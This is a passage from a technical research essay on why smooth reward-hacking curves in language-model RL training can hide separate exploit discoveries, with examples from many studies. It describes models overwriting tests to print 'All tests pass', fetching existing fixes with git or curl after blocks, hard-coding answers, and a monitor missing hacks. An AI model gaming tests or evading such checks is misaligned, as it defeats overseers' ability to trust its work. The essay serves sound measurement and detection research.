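Linked discoveries have the same effect as one exploit with a large weight. If five of the ten exploits take off at the same step, perhaps because learning to edit one kind of test file teaches the model to edit others, their increases coincide and look like one exploit with a weight of 50%. Smoothness therefore depends on the number of independent onsets, and even fifty exploits could produce a single jump if they all depend on the same skill.

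Competition between exploits can also leave the first jump visible in the aggregate curve. In Lyu and colleagues' experiments, all 14 patterns were available on every problem, but a response could mainly follow only one, and once a pattern took over, it crowded out the rest. Twelve of the 36 main runs had an onset, with 14 onsets in total. Each of those twelve runs had one or two jumps, many fewer than we would expect if the exploits had ramped up independently.

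Later discoveries in these runs can also be hard to see because a new exploit may replace an old one instead of adding to it. In four further runs, the researchers seeded only two patterns, one that the model produced more often and one that the judge accepted more often. The more common pattern always had its onset first, but in three of the runs the other followed 10, 20 or 130 steps later and replaced it by step 300. With one judge, the switch was from "{", which the judge had accepted on 69% of test problems, to "Thought process:", which it had accepted on 86%. If the model had switched completely at those acceptance rates, the rate of successful hacks would have risen by 17 points while the rate of attempted hacks stayed the same. The convolution formula can't describe this because it assumes that an exploit's rate never falls as another replaces it.

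### Token learning in pretraining

The best large-scale demonstration that separate jumps can add up to a smooth curve comes from pretraining, when a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large body of text. The model's average error, called the loss, falls along a smooth power law as training goes on. In *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) recorded the loss on individual tokens in fixed validation texts. The same word in two places counts as two tokens, since one may be much harder to predict than the other.

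For most of training, the loss on a typical token stayed near one of two levels, with a short drop between them. The researchers fitted each token's loss history with a sigmoid, the same S-shape as the logistic ramp, to estimate when the drop occurred, how large it was and how sharp. They then replaced every token's fitted drop with one average drop, kept only the measured timings, and convolved the two. In their main run, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on 300 billion tokens, the result closely matched the measured slope of the overall loss. It also matched closely when they put the amount of data or the size of the model on the horizontal axis, for a total of over 110 training runs. In four smaller checks with different data mixtures and tokenizers, the reconstruction explained 95.5% to 98.8% of the variance in the slope.

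Part of this agreement is automatic, because the average of good fits must resemble the average loss. Replacing the individual drops with a single shape is the informative step, because the reconstruction would have failed if late drops had been much slower than early ones. Its success does not show that all drops are alike. The average drop in each of seven kinds of text, from web pages to code, had almost exactly the same shape as the overall average, but averages over many tokens can agree even when the tokens within each group differ widely.

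Experiments on synthetic arithmetic problems provide stronger evidence that the timings cause the shape of the total. When the training data contained equal numbers of problems at ten levels of difficulty, the model learned the easy ones first and the hard ones last, and the average loss fell in a nearly straight line. The ten-exploit example gives the same shape when onsets are evenly spread. Wang, Yang and colleagues also resumed training with more of the problems that the model was about to learn. The losses on individual validation problems then dropped earlier but, on the whole, no more steeply. When these problems' share of the training mix was raised by 10 percentage points, the model reached a target loss 2.3 to 5.6 times sooner, depending on the stage at which training resumed.

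The same arithmetic applies to exploits, since a hacking rate is also an average of many curves, but the conditions that made the token average so smooth apply less well. The researchers released loss histories for a million tokens, whereas a training run may contain a few dozen exploits, or only one. Random onsets that would leave obvious plateaus in an average of ten exploits even out in an average of a million tokens. The timings of the tokens were also much less random, with the loss on a given token dropping at about the same point in runs with different random seeds. In pretraining, the text supplies the correct next token even if the model gave it a low probability, but in reinforcement learning the model has to produce an exploit before it can learn from it, so the onset depends partly on luck.

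Unlike tokens, two exploits on the same task can also reduce each other's contribution to the total. The token study therefore shows that short, separate transitions can produce a very smooth curve, but not whether the exploits in a particular run are numerous and independent enough to produce one.

### Averages in psychology

Psychologists met this problem long before language models existed, though they usually averaged over people or animals, whereas the hacking rate averages over exploits. *Slow or sudden* (Moore and Kuchibhotla, 2022) traces the concern to the 1930s, when Krechevsky argued that researchers could learn about the behaviour of organisms only by studying individuals. In 1956, W. K. Estes warned that an unlimited variety of individual curves can produce the same mean curve, so averaged data generally can't reveal the form of individual learning.

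Smith and Ell (2015), in *One Giant Leap for Categorizers*, illustrate Estes's argument with a simulation. Fifty imaginary learners sort objects into two categories over 100 short blocks of trials. Each performs at about chance until a certain block and almost perfectly from then on. That block varies between learners, with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 32. The average performance rises gradually, although no learner improves gradually. The rise is smooth because each learner makes up only a fiftieth of the average, so a jump of 50 points moves it by one point. Overlapping ramps can't explain the smoothness, since each jump is instantaneous. The statisticians Kneip and Gasser write more generally that shifts in timing between curves can smear the structure of their average or make it disappear.

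Real learners improved through a mix of gradual and sudden changes. Donner and Hardy (2015), in *Piecewise power laws in individual learning curves*, analysed 25,280 individual curves, each with 500 scores, from people who practised one of four tasks on the brain-training site Lumosity. For every task, a single smooth power law fitted the average curve almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.99. For individuals, a model that joined several power laws end to end fitted better, and two or three pieces were most common. A new piece usually began with a drop in performance, but in more than 80% of cases it overtook the old one within 50 exercises. Donner and Hardy think these people switched to a strategy that was worse at first but better in the long run.

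However, one power law per person explained 86% of the variation in scores, after a correction for measurement noise. Allowing each person several successive power laws raised this to about 91%. Each person improved mostly gradually, with occasional shifts that the average hid. Exploit rates could behave similarly, rising slowly for long periods and quickly only now and then.

### Smooth curves without hidden jumps

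A smooth hacking-rate curve can also arise without jumps. In the example with 20-step spacing, suppose instead that the model's use of all ten exploits rises together, with each exploit's rate equal to the original aggregate rate at every step. Because the weights add up to 1, the aggregate curve stays the same. But no exploit's rate now climbs faster than 0.57 points per step, compared with 5 points per step when the exploits took off one by one.

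*Revisiting Hebb* (Musfeld and Oberauer, 2026) presents a similar pair of simulations for memory experiments in which participants see one list repeatedly among other lists. In one simulation, all participants improve gradually at different speeds. In the other, each participant learns the list in a single repetition, but the timing varies between participants. The two average curves are almost identical.

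To find out which was closer to the truth, they analysed individual data from two real experiments with about 300 participants each. Their statistical model estimated a starting point and a speed of learning for every participant, so it could have detected slow improvement from the first repetition. Instead, the estimates showed a delay followed by a steep rise, and some participants never learned the list. The jumps were real in this case, but the average curves would have looked much the same without them.

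Noisy individual curves can also mislead. Donner and Hardy tested their method on simulated learners whose true curves they knew. Even with a strict rule against adding unnecessary pieces, the method split about 18% of the truly smooth curves into two or more pieces, and it missed every break in about 22% of the curves that had any.

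## What averaging over exploits, environments and runs conceals

A model can switch from one exploit to another while its aggregate hacking rate hardly changes. Changes in the mix of training tasks and differences between repeated runs can also distort the curve, even when the model has only one exploit.

### One strategy in place of another

A single named exploit can cover several strategies. In Wu and Tang's experiments, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B could rewrite the function that tested their code. A submission earned 0.5 for compiling and 3 more for passing the tests. At step 5, Phi-4-mini wrote a program to decide whether two strings are exactly one edit apart, and added its own tests. One test wrongly expected the answer "no" for "abc" and "abdc", which are one edit apart, so the program failed it and earned only 0.5. By step 100, the model was replacing the tests with a line that printed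 "All tests pass", which earned the full 3.5 whether or not the solution worked.

A detector that flags every rewritten test function would count both submissions as the same exploit. The hacking rate it measures could be equally high at step 5 and step 100, even though the early method mostly failed and the later one couldn't fail. Both models showed the two waves of rewriting, with honest attempts between them, in all five random seeds.

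Wu and Tang limited how many correct solutions, out of the 256 rollouts in each step, could contribute to the update. Lowering the limit from 50 to 10 shortened the honest period, so the second wave came earlier. On easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept writing honest solutions and never went back to rewriting the tests, while Llama, which solved fewer problems, did. Wu and Tang suggest that the honest attempts helped the models learn what a passing submission looks like. A simpler explanation is that a print statement always gets full marks, so this version of the hack would spread once the model had sampled it a few times, whatever it had learned in between.

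Lyu and colleagues explain when a new exploit can displace a dominant one. Under GRPO, a pattern spreads when the judge accepts it more often than the average response in its group. In their runs with two seeded patterns, the judges initially accepted 21% to 22% of responses, so "{", with an acceptance rate of 69%, and "Thought process:", with 86%, could both spread. Once "{" filled most of each group, the average approached 69%, and another pattern could spread only if its acceptance rate was higher and the model still produced it. In a run with a different pair, the pattern with the higher acceptance rate had vanished from the outputs by the time the other dominated, so the first exploit stayed dominant.

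Blocking the dominant exploit can also let another take its place. Lyu and colleagues repeated two runs with a rule that rejected the originally dominant pattern. A different pattern became dominant in each, and hacking began only 10 steps later in one run and 20 steps later in the other.

*Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes something similar in the training of a much larger coding model. The tasks came from real software repositories whose later versions already contained the fix that the model had to write. To stop the model from looking it up, the developers removed the links to other copies and versions of the repository. In later stages of reinforcement learning, the model found new ways to reach the fix, either reconnecting the local repository to GitHub with "git remote add" or downloading the history with "git clone" or "curl".

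The developers blocked any command that combined a repository link with a word such as "git", "curl" or "wget". They couldn't cut off the network entirely, because honest work needs it for installing packages and reading documentation. After inspecting transcripts by hand, they concluded that the block had effectively eliminated the hacking. The report gives no separate rate for each route, so it doesn't show how quickly each one spread. A single rate for "copied the existing fix" would have combined all the routes, so a developer couldn't have told from it whether the first repair had failed or the model had found a way around it.

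Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, made this cycle part of the training. Their model proposed plans under simulated regulations, some based on real laws as they stood before legislators closed known loopholes. Whenever the model exploited a loophole, the researchers added a rule against it to the next prompt, and plans that broke one of these rules earned no reward. In the environments based on real laws, the model rediscovered 61% of the loopholes that authorities later closed.

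The average reward in this set-up doesn't track the number of those discoveries. A valid plan earns 0.5, or 1 if it beats the best score so far, plus up to 1 for its rank within its group. The rank reward averages about 0.5 in every group, so the mean reward for valid plans stays between roughly 1 and 1.5 no matter how many loopholes the model has found.

### Late starters in a pooled rate

EleutherAI measured hacking separately for different kinds of exploit at eight checkpoints. At the first checkpoint, it found two hacks in about 10,000 attempts, each of a different kind. Four other kinds, including ones that tamper with Python's import system or its profiler, produced no hacks before checkpoint 25.

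| Checkpoint | All exploits | The four late kinds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.029% | 0% |
| 6 | 0.30% | 0% |
| 15 | 0.45% | 0% |
| 25 | 1.1% | 0.099% |
| 44 | 6.6% | 4.0% |
| 76 | 35% | 33% |
| 100 | 44% | 39% |
| 228 | 61% | 44% |

Between checkpoints 25 and 76, the rate for the late kinds of exploit rose more than 300-fold, while the pooled rate rose about 32-fold. The pooled rate had been climbing since the first checkpoint, so it doesn't show when the late kinds began. A developer who saw only the pooled rate of 0.45% at checkpoint 15 might have assumed that every kind of exploit was already in occasional use.

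These figures come from supervised fine-tuning, so no reward reinforced the model's first use of a late exploit. In reinforcement learning, discovering an exploit involves that reinforcement. Each test problem also included a hint about how to carry out its exploit. Even so, the data show that a pooled rate can hide differences in when each exploit first appears. EleutherAI notes that the late exploits were generally more complicated.

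In reinforcement learning, exploits can start even further apart. Six planted biases took hold in Wang and colleagues' runs, which covered eight settings. If each of the six had ended up in all responses, the average over the eight settings would have risen in stages over more than 400 steps and levelled off at 75%.

A hacking rate can also combine accidental and deliberate hacks. EleutherAI searched the model's written reasoning for words such as "exploit", "cheat" and "bypass". At checkpoint 15, the reasoning behind 62.5% of 56 hacks contained no such word, and the model seemed to have arrived at those hacks through ordinary reasoning. By checkpoint 44, the share had fallen to 16.7% of 192 hacks.

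Reward curves also mix hacking with real progress. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to write programs in Dafny, a language that can check mathematically whether code meets a formal specification. The average reward on validation problems rose from 0.022 to 0.581 by step 430. Tan then read the logged answers to five of these problems. One specification required only that the result not be negative, so the model returned 0. Another included a helper function that already computed the answer, and the model called it. Code that compiled but failed the check could still earn 0.1. Tan concluded that the curve did not measure progress on the intended task, though five problems are too few to estimate how much each behaviour contributed to the reward.

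### A changing mix of tasks

The aggregate rate depends on the tasks in the batch as well as on the model. Suppose a batch contains three kinds of task, and the model hacks 90% of the time on kind A, 20% on kind B and never on kind C. The table shows the aggregate rate at the start and after two different changes. Each cell lists the share of rollouts, then the hacking rate.

| | Start | Same model, more of A | More hacking, more of C |
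|---|---|---|---|
| Kind A | 10% × 90% | 30% × 90% | 5% × 95% |
| Kind B | 40% × 20% | 40% × 20% | 25% × 25% |
| Kind C | 50% × 0% | 30% × 0% | 70% × 5% |
| Aggregate rate H | **17%** | **35%** | **14.5%** |

In the middle column, the aggregate rate more than doubles although no fₖ has changed. In the last column, it falls although the model hacks more on every kind of task. The change in H between any two steps splits exactly into a part from behaviour and a part from the mix:

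ΔH = Σₖ (average wₖ) · Δfₖ + Σₖ (average fₖ) · Δwₖ

Each average is taken over the two steps. The middle column's 18-point rise comes entirely from the mix. In the last column, behaviour adds 5 points and the mix removes 7.5, for a net fall of 2.5. Developers can calculate both parts if they record each rollout's kind of task, but they can't calculate them from H(t) alone.

A new exploit that is possible in 1% of the tasks raises H by at most one point, from 17% to 18%, and by less if the model already hacked on some of those tasks in another way. Moving about 1.1% of the batch from kind C to kind A would also raise H by one point, even if the model discovered nothing new. If each training step used 16 randomly chosen prompts, about 85% of steps would contain none of the tasks with the new exploit, so the one-point rise would be hard to distinguish from noise.

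The training algorithm can itself change the mix of rollouts being averaged. Tan explains that DAPO discards every prompt whose rollouts all earned the same reward. Suppose a prompt gets eight rollouts, an exploit always earns the reward, and everything else fails. When the model uses the exploit half the time, almost every group contains both outcomes and stays in the batch. When it uses the exploit 95% of the time, all eight rollouts hack in about 66% of groups, and the algorithm discards those groups. For every 100 rollouts generated on these tasks, 100 · (f − f⁸) hacks remain, where f is the fraction of rollouts that use the exploit. That number falls from about 50 to 29 even though the exploit's rate has nearly doubled. A hacking rate calculated only from the remaining rollouts across all tasks could therefore fall as the exploit becomes universal. To avoid this, developers would have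 to count hacks before discarding anything.

Repairing the tasks also changes the mix. After finding the weak specifications, Tan used a language model to rate problems from a larger benchmark and kept those that weren't too easy and had faithful specifications that didn't give away the answer. This left 1,149 of 2,334 problems, and only 196 of the 677 from the same source as the original training set. If a developer switched to a filtered set like this mid-run, the hacking rate could drop at the next step, before the weights changed.

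### Hacking that spreads from task to task

The weighted sum treats each fₖ as a separate curve, but all of them depend on the same model weights, so an update that rewards a hack on one problem can make hacking more likely on others. Deng and colleagues included this effect in SimHack, a simulator of training runs. They also recorded 325 real runs with 33 training recipes that varied in model size, prompt order, number of rollouts and learning rate.

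SimHack gives each prompt three probabilities, for a correct answer, a hack and anything else. For the run_tests() environment, the researchers estimated the starting values from 1,024 answers per prompt. At each simulated step, the program draws outcomes for the prompts in the batch and then updates the probabilities for every prompt, including those outside the batch. Leaving out some refinements, the push that the hacks in a batch give to the log-odds of hacking on prompt i is

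push on prompt i = average over the batch of (advantage of the hack × uⱼ · vᵢ)

Here uⱼ is a short list of numbers describing how a hack on prompt j affects other prompts, and vᵢ describes how prompt i responds. SimHack fits both to real runs. Fitting these lists is much easier than estimating a separate effect for every pair of prompts, since 992 problems make nearly a million ordered pairs. The effects can be negative, and correct answers have their own uⱼ, so success on one problem can make hacking less likely on another.

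SimHack learned from ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model and then predicted the median onset for eight recipes with a 4-billion-parameter model. Its average error was 11.3%, about half the error of estimates from five real runs of the same recipe. This result supports the simulator as a whole but isn't evidence for any particular pair of prompts.

Hacking also appears to spread between prompts, since it could hardly have become dominant if the model had to learn it separately on each one. The runs with the larger model averaged about 190 steps of 16 prompts each, so the model would have seen each of the 992 problems about three times. By Phan and colleagues' bound, learning to hack on one prompt in isolation would take at least 69 visits on average at a starting rate of 0.09%.

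A few prompts may start this process. In the environment where the exploit is hard-coding the examples, the most common flawed answers were incorrect algorithms that happened to pass them. Obvious hard-coding was much rarer at first but eventually dominated training. Deng and colleagues ranked the prompts by how strongly a hack on one increased hacking on the others. For the top-ranked prompt, about colouring a grid, they show an answer that returned stored results for three grid sizes and 0 for everything else. Hacks on a handful of such prompts would barely raise H(t) when they first appeared, even if they later affected the whole run.

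The order of the prompts also affects when hacking begins. Deng and colleagues used SimHack to choose four orders that it predicted would delay hacking, then tested them in real training. Hacking began 96.6% later on average than with four ordinary orders of the same problems.

Coupling can pull separate jumps together until they become visible. Take the example of ten exploits with onsets 20 steps apart, whose log-odds each rise by 0.2 per step. Neighbouring exploits are then always 4 apart in log-odds. Suppose that each exploit, once the model has adopted it, adds 0.1 per step to the log-odds of all the exploits still to come. If we treat an exploit as fully adopted from its onset, the wait for the next onset is

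4 / (0.2 + 0.1n) steps

where n is the number already adopted. The wait is 13 steps after the first onset, 10 after the second, and less than 4 before the last. All ten onsets now fit into 61 steps, compared with 180 before. The aggregate rate, which used to climb almost in a straight line at 0.5 points per step, speeds up from about 0.75 to 2.75 points per step. Stronger coupling would turn the whole rise into a single jump.

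The example assumes coupling between different exploits, but SimHack measured coupling between problems that share one loophole. Learning to overwrite the tests on one problem probably transfers more easily to another problem with the same loophole than to an unrelated exploit. Strong coupling between problems that share a loophole also makes the exploit's rate rise more steeply, because the model starts using the exploit on many problems at about the same time. Without that coupling, fₖ would be an average of many jumps, one for each problem.

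### Averages over repeated runs

Researchers often repeat a run with different random seeds and plot the average hacking rate. If hacking starts at a different time in each run, the average rises more gradually than the rate in any single run, just as the total rate rises smoothly when a model finds several exploits at different times. The average of ten runs in which the model finds the same exploit at different times can look identical to the curve from one run in which it finds ten exploits.

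Repeated runs by Deng and colleagues give an idea of the size of this effect. The median onset of five runs differed from that of five others by about 24% on average. Medians of five runs vary less than single runs do, so if onsets are roughly normally distributed, this difference corresponds to a standard deviation between single runs of about 39% of the median.

Suppose the median onset is at step 100 and each run rises from 10% to 90% in 22 steps, following the same ramp as in the ten-exploit example. The average of many such runs takes about 100 steps to cover that range and never climbs faster than about 1 point per step. A reader who saw only the average would think the change took nearly five times as long as it did in each run.

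The spread also depends on the recipe. The error was 9% when the easiest problems came first and 45% when the problems most prone to hacking came last. It was exactly zero for the recipe with a low learning rate, probably because none of those runs reached 50%, rather than because they all began hacking at the same step. When a run never reached 50%, the researchers recorded its final step as the onset, so a group of such runs would show no spread.

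An average can also be the same whether every run has a moderate hacking rate or some runs have a high rate and the others have none. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports this kind of split in models trained on addition, rather than in hacking rates. The researchers trained many models with different random seeds and tested them on longer sums than they had trained on. At many model sizes, the scores formed a high cluster and a low cluster with few in between. By choosing particular seeds, the researchers could produce either a sudden breakthrough or a smooth improvement as the models grew.

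Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, found a similar split between models that learned to hack and models that didn't. They trained two Olmo models and two GPT-OSS models on programming problems that allowed three known hacks. In one experiment, they first fine-tuned each model on about 70,000 artificial documents describing the hacks, then ran reinforcement learning with two seeds per model and a prompt that didn't mention the hacks. Both Olmo models learned to hack in both runs, and neither GPT-OSS model did in either. If the Olmo runs had all reached a 100% hacking rate and the GPT-OSS runs had stayed at zero, the average over the eight runs would have levelled off at 50%, a rate that no single run settled at. When they combined the documents with a prompt that described the hacks, all four models learned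 them.

Averaging each exploit's rate separately can still hide a switch from one exploit to another if the switch happens at different times in different runs. In the two runs where Lyu and colleagues seeded "{" and "Thought process:", the first pattern had its onset at step 40, but its replacement followed at step 50 in one run and step 170 in the other. An average of the two runs would show a mixture of the patterns for much of the time between steps 50 and 170, although each model probably relied mostly on one.

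Averages can also hide a model that stops hacking. In another experiment, Golechha and colleagues described the hacks in the prompt and told the models not to use them. They trained each of the four models three times, varying the strength of a penalty for straying too far from its original behaviour. In most of these twelve runs the model learned to hack anyway, but in one, the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model learned to hack and then stopped. Even if the hacking rate in one run fell from 100% to zero, the average of the twelve would fall by only about 8 percentage points, which could look like a slight decline in all of them.

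When the researchers trained for longer, the reward in several runs collapsed to nearly zero before the model learned to hack again, more robustly. They don't know why, or whether it was only a fault in the training process. An average over runs that collapsed at different times would show a shallow dip, or none at all.

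## What sparse checkpoints, smoothing and small samples do to the curve

Even the rate of a single exploit in a single run can appear to rise gradually if the developer measures it at only a few checkpoints, smooths the curve or samples only a few rollouts at each checkpoint. These choices also change when the exploit appears to start.

### Checkpoints 50 steps apart

Suppose an exploit's rate climbs in a straight line from 0% at step 100 to 100% at step 120. If the developer tests only the checkpoints at steps 100 and 150 and joins the two points, the plotted ramp is 50 steps long and climbs by 2 percentage points per step instead of the real 5. The plot looks even more gradual if a checkpoint falls inside the ramp. For example, a ramp from step 140 to step 160 gives rates of 0%, 50% and 100% at steps 100, 150 and 200, which looks like 100 steps of steady growth. When checkpoints are 50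 steps apart, a 20-step ramp has a 40% chance of containing one.

Suppose another exploit has its onset at step 140 and climbs from step 130 to step 150. Its plotted line also runs from 0% at step 100 to 100% at step 150, so the two discoveries look simultaneous, although the model had fully adopted one exploit before it started using the other. If each is possible in a tenth of the rollouts, the aggregate curve looks as if the model had found a single exploit possible in a fifth of them.

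Evenly spaced checkpoints can make a stepped curve look straight. In the earlier example, ten exploits have onsets 40 steps apart. If the checkpoints are also 40 steps apart, the aggregate curve rises 10 points between consecutive checkpoints, so the plotted values lie on a straight line except at the two ends of the rise.

Medical statisticians call this problem interval censoring. *Causal mediation analysis for time-to-event outcomes* defines it as knowing only that an event happened after one observation and no later than the next. An onset between steps 100 and 150 and another between steps 150 and 200 could be anywhere from one step to almost 100 steps apart.

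Analysts often assign an onset a single time when they know only the interval it fell in. If onsets are equally likely anywhere in a 50-step interval, recording them at the end makes them 25 steps late on average. Recording them at the midpoint removes the average delay, but a single onset can still be off by up to 25 steps. This choice can change a study's conclusion. *Data-driven simulations to assess the impact of study imperfections in time-to-event analyses* examined 285 cases of cognitive impairment that began between medical visits about 92 days apart. When onset was set at the midpoint, patients who had recently taken benzodiazepines developed impairment at 1.47 times the rate of other patients (95% interval 1.09 to 2.00). When it was set at the later visit, the ratio was 1.21 (0.87 to 1.68), which is compatible with no effect.

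*Estimation of colorectal adenoma recurrence with dependent censoring* warns that using midpoints can bias estimates, especially early in a study, and can make them look too precise because it treats guessed times as known. It finds that midpoints don't bias the share of patients whose disease has returned by the end of the trial, as long as the timing of check-ups is unrelated to the disease. Coarse checkpoints should similarly give a fair count of the exploits in use at the end of a run, even when they give little information about the order of discovery.

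Turnbull's algorithm, a standard method for interval-censored data, estimates the distribution of event times from the intervals without guessing exact times. But its estimate is defined only at the interval boundaries. If a developer tests every exploit at the same checkpoints, the algorithm can give the share of onsets in each interval but can't show whether they were spread out or bunched within it.

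Sometimes the interval between checkpoints is a whole phase of training. When Khalifa and colleagues tested their models on HumanEval, a set of Python problems, they measured hacking before training, after fine-tuning and after reinforcement learning. Qwen3-8B's rate was 3% before reinforcement learning and 17% after. These numbers fit a slow climb as well as they fit a jump at any point in the run.

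Researchers ran into the same problem in language models before they studied reward hacking this way. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, trained versions of BERT, a model that learns by filling in hidden words. When they discouraged the model from attending to grammatically related words, its use of surrounding text improved at different times for different passage lengths, starting with the longest. The ordinary version seemed to improve at every length at once. However, it did so later in training, where the researchers had saved fewer checkpoints, and they say the wider gaps could explain why the improvements looked simultaneous. Even in the version with visibly separate jumps, the overall validation loss fell smoothly.

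Sparse checkpoints can also miss a change that reverses itself. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to answer questions by searching Wikipedia and tested it every 10 steps. In one run, its accuracy collapsed and recovered between about steps 130 and 190. Tests every 100 steps would have missed both the collapse and the recovery. Similarly, an exploit that the model adopts and then drops between two checkpoints does not appear in the curve.

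### Logarithmic spacing

Some researchers space checkpoints logarithmically, for example at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, ..., 512. This suits quantities such as pretraining loss, which change quickly at the start of training and slowly later. But exploits can take off just as quickly late in a run as early. These checkpoints are 16 steps apart around step 20 and 256 steps apart around step 300. If ten exploits took off 20 steps apart between steps 270 and 450, they would all fall between the checkpoints at steps 256 and 512 and look like a single rise.

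Log-spaced checkpoints look evenly spaced on a logarithmic horizontal axis, which hides the widening gaps between them. EleutherAI's roughly log-spaced tests, for instance, included no checkpoint between 100 and 228. A developer who needs fine resolution early in training can start with log-spaced checkpoints and switch to even spacing once the gap reaches the largest acceptable error in the estimated time of onset.

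### Moving averages

When a developer does record the hacking rate at every step, the plot is jagged, and plotting software often smooths it with an exponential moving average. If x(t) is the raw rate at step t and s(t) the smoothed one, then

s(t) = α·s(t − 1) + (1 − α)·x(t)

The smoothing weight α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the previous smoothed value to keep. Suppose the raw rate has been 0 for a long time and jumps to 1. At each step after that, the gap between the smoothed rate and 1 shrinks by a factor of α. After n steps the gap is αⁿ, so the smoothed rate is

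1 − αⁿ

When the raw rate jumps in one step, an exponential moving average with weight α on its previous value reaches a fraction q of the jump after ln(1 − q)/ln α steps. Going from 10% to 90% of the jump therefore takes ln 9/(−ln α) steps, or about 21 steps when α is 0.9 and 219 when α is 0.99.

| Effect of the smoothing weight | 0.9 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Time from 10% to 90% after a jump from 0% to 100% | 21 steps | 219 steps |
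| Delay in reaching 50% after a jump from 0% to 100% | 7 steps | 69 steps |
| Delay in reaching 50% after a jump from 0% to 60% | 17 steps | 178 steps |
| Number of raw points whose plain average is equally noisy | 19 | 199 |

The delay at a fixed threshold depends on how far the rate rises, as the middle rows show. Two runs in which hacking takes over at the same step will therefore have different smoothed onsets if one levels off at 60% and the other at 100%. Smoothing can also keep the curve from ever reaching the threshold. If the rate jumps from 0% to 60% at step 100 of a 200-step run, a curve smoothed at 0.99 reaches only 38% by the end. An analyst applying a 50% threshold to this curve would conclude that hacking never became dominant. Deng and colleagues assign the final step as the onset in such runs, which here would be 100 steps late.

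Smoothing also makes the choice of threshold matter more. After a jump from 0% to 100%, the raw data give the same onset for every threshold. At a weight of 0.99, the smoothed rate passes 10% after about 10 steps and 90% after about 229. An analyst who tried several thresholds to check for sharpness would wrongly conclude that the change was gradual. (This doesn't explain the widest of the threshold-dependent onset intervals that Wang and colleagues report, since they averaged over only five steps.)

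Wang and colleagues used a centred average, which gives equal weight to the current step, the two before it and the two after it. If the rate jumps from 0% to 100% at step 100, their average shows 20% at step 98, 40% at step 99, 60% at step 100 and 100% at step 102. The 50% crossing stays in the right place, but the rise appears to start two steps early, or 25 steps early with a 51-step window. An analyst could then blame the wrong event, such as a change in the training data shortly before the real jump.

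For past data, a centred average is usually better than an exponential one. A 19-step window removes as much noise as an exponential average with a weight of 0.9, takes about 15 steps to go from 10% to 90% after a jump, and doesn't delay the 50% crossing. It can't replace the exponential average for live monitoring because it needs data from later steps.

Heavy smoothing can blend discoveries that were clearly separate in the raw data. In the staircase with onsets 40 steps apart, the slope swings above and below its mean by roughly 84%. An exponential average with a weight of 0.9 reduces the swing to about 47%. A weight of 0.99 reduces it to about 5% once the smoothed line is rising at a steady average rate. That is less than the 14% in the unsmoothed example with 20-step spacing, which already looked almost straight.

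A simple safeguard is to plot the raw points beneath the smoothed line and state the smoothing method. Readers can then see whether the raw values moved with the smoothed line or had already jumped. Jayadas and colleagues plot their training curves this way, with a centred average over a faint line of per-step values.

### Noise in each point

Smoothing is popular because each raw point is noisy. If n independent rollouts each hack with probability p, the standard error of the measured rate is

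√(p(1 − p)/n)

With 256 rollouts and a rate of 50%, the standard error is 3.1 percentage points. The staircase with 40-step spacing never departs from a straight line by more than 1.4 points, so a single step's data can't distinguish the two. Splitting the 256 rollouts equally among ten exploits leaves about 26 for each, which raises the standard error near 50% to about 10 points.

The real error is often larger because rollouts on the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which add a term for how strongly results within a group move together. With m rollouts per prompt and a correlation of ρ between any two of them, the variance grows by a factor of

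1 + (m − 1)·ρ

If the model either always or never hacks on a given prompt, rollouts on the same prompt are perfectly correlated (ρ = 1), and a batch of 256 rollouts on 16 prompts is as informative as 16 independent rollouts. The standard error at a 50% hacking rate is then 12.5 percentage points. Splitting the curve by exploit makes this worse, since ten equally common exploits get an average of only 1.6 prompts each per step. If the prompts are drawn at random, about 19% of steps contain no prompt where a particular exploit is possible.

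The usual error bars, about two standard errors on each side, also fail for small samples and extreme rates. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, point out that the formula gives a standard error of zero if a model fails every question, which implies that its true success rate is certainly zero. In their simulations with 100 questions, 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Wilson intervals, which remain reliable for small samples, or Bayesian ones. With no hacks in 26 rollouts, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 0% to about 13%.

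Noise can also make an onset appear too early. Suppose the true hacking rate has levelled off at 45% and the analyst defines onset as the first step with a measured rate of at least 50%. With 256 independent rollouts per step, chance alone produces such a reading in about 6% of steps, which gives roughly a 70% chance of a false onset within 20 steps. This hardly matters on a steep ramp, which goes from 45% to 50% in a step or two, but on a slow ramp it helps to require two high readings in a row.

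### When no hacks appear

Early in a run, most exploits will show no hacks at all in a test. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that would still produce this result at least 5% of the time satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln 0.05 is about −3, so

p ≈ 3/n

If 1,000 attempts contain no hacks, the 95% upper bound on the hacking rate is 0.3%. At that rate, a training batch of 256 independent rollouts has about a 54% chance of containing at least one hack, so training could start rewarding the exploit almost immediately. A developer would need about 3,300 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing the run_tests() exploit at least once at its starting rate of 0.09%.

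Small samples can miss common exploits too. Wang and colleagues tested two versions of a monitor, a language model that read three responses from each of 16 evenly spaced training steps. Both versions raised no alarm in three of the six runs where hacking took hold. If a fifth of responses contain the planted feature, a sample of three will miss it about half the time. But in one of the missed runs, the HealthBench run with the word bonus, the feature had spread to 60% of responses by step 111. At that rate, a sample of three would miss it only 6% of the time, so the monitor probably read examples without flagging them as hacks.

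### Whether to split the data

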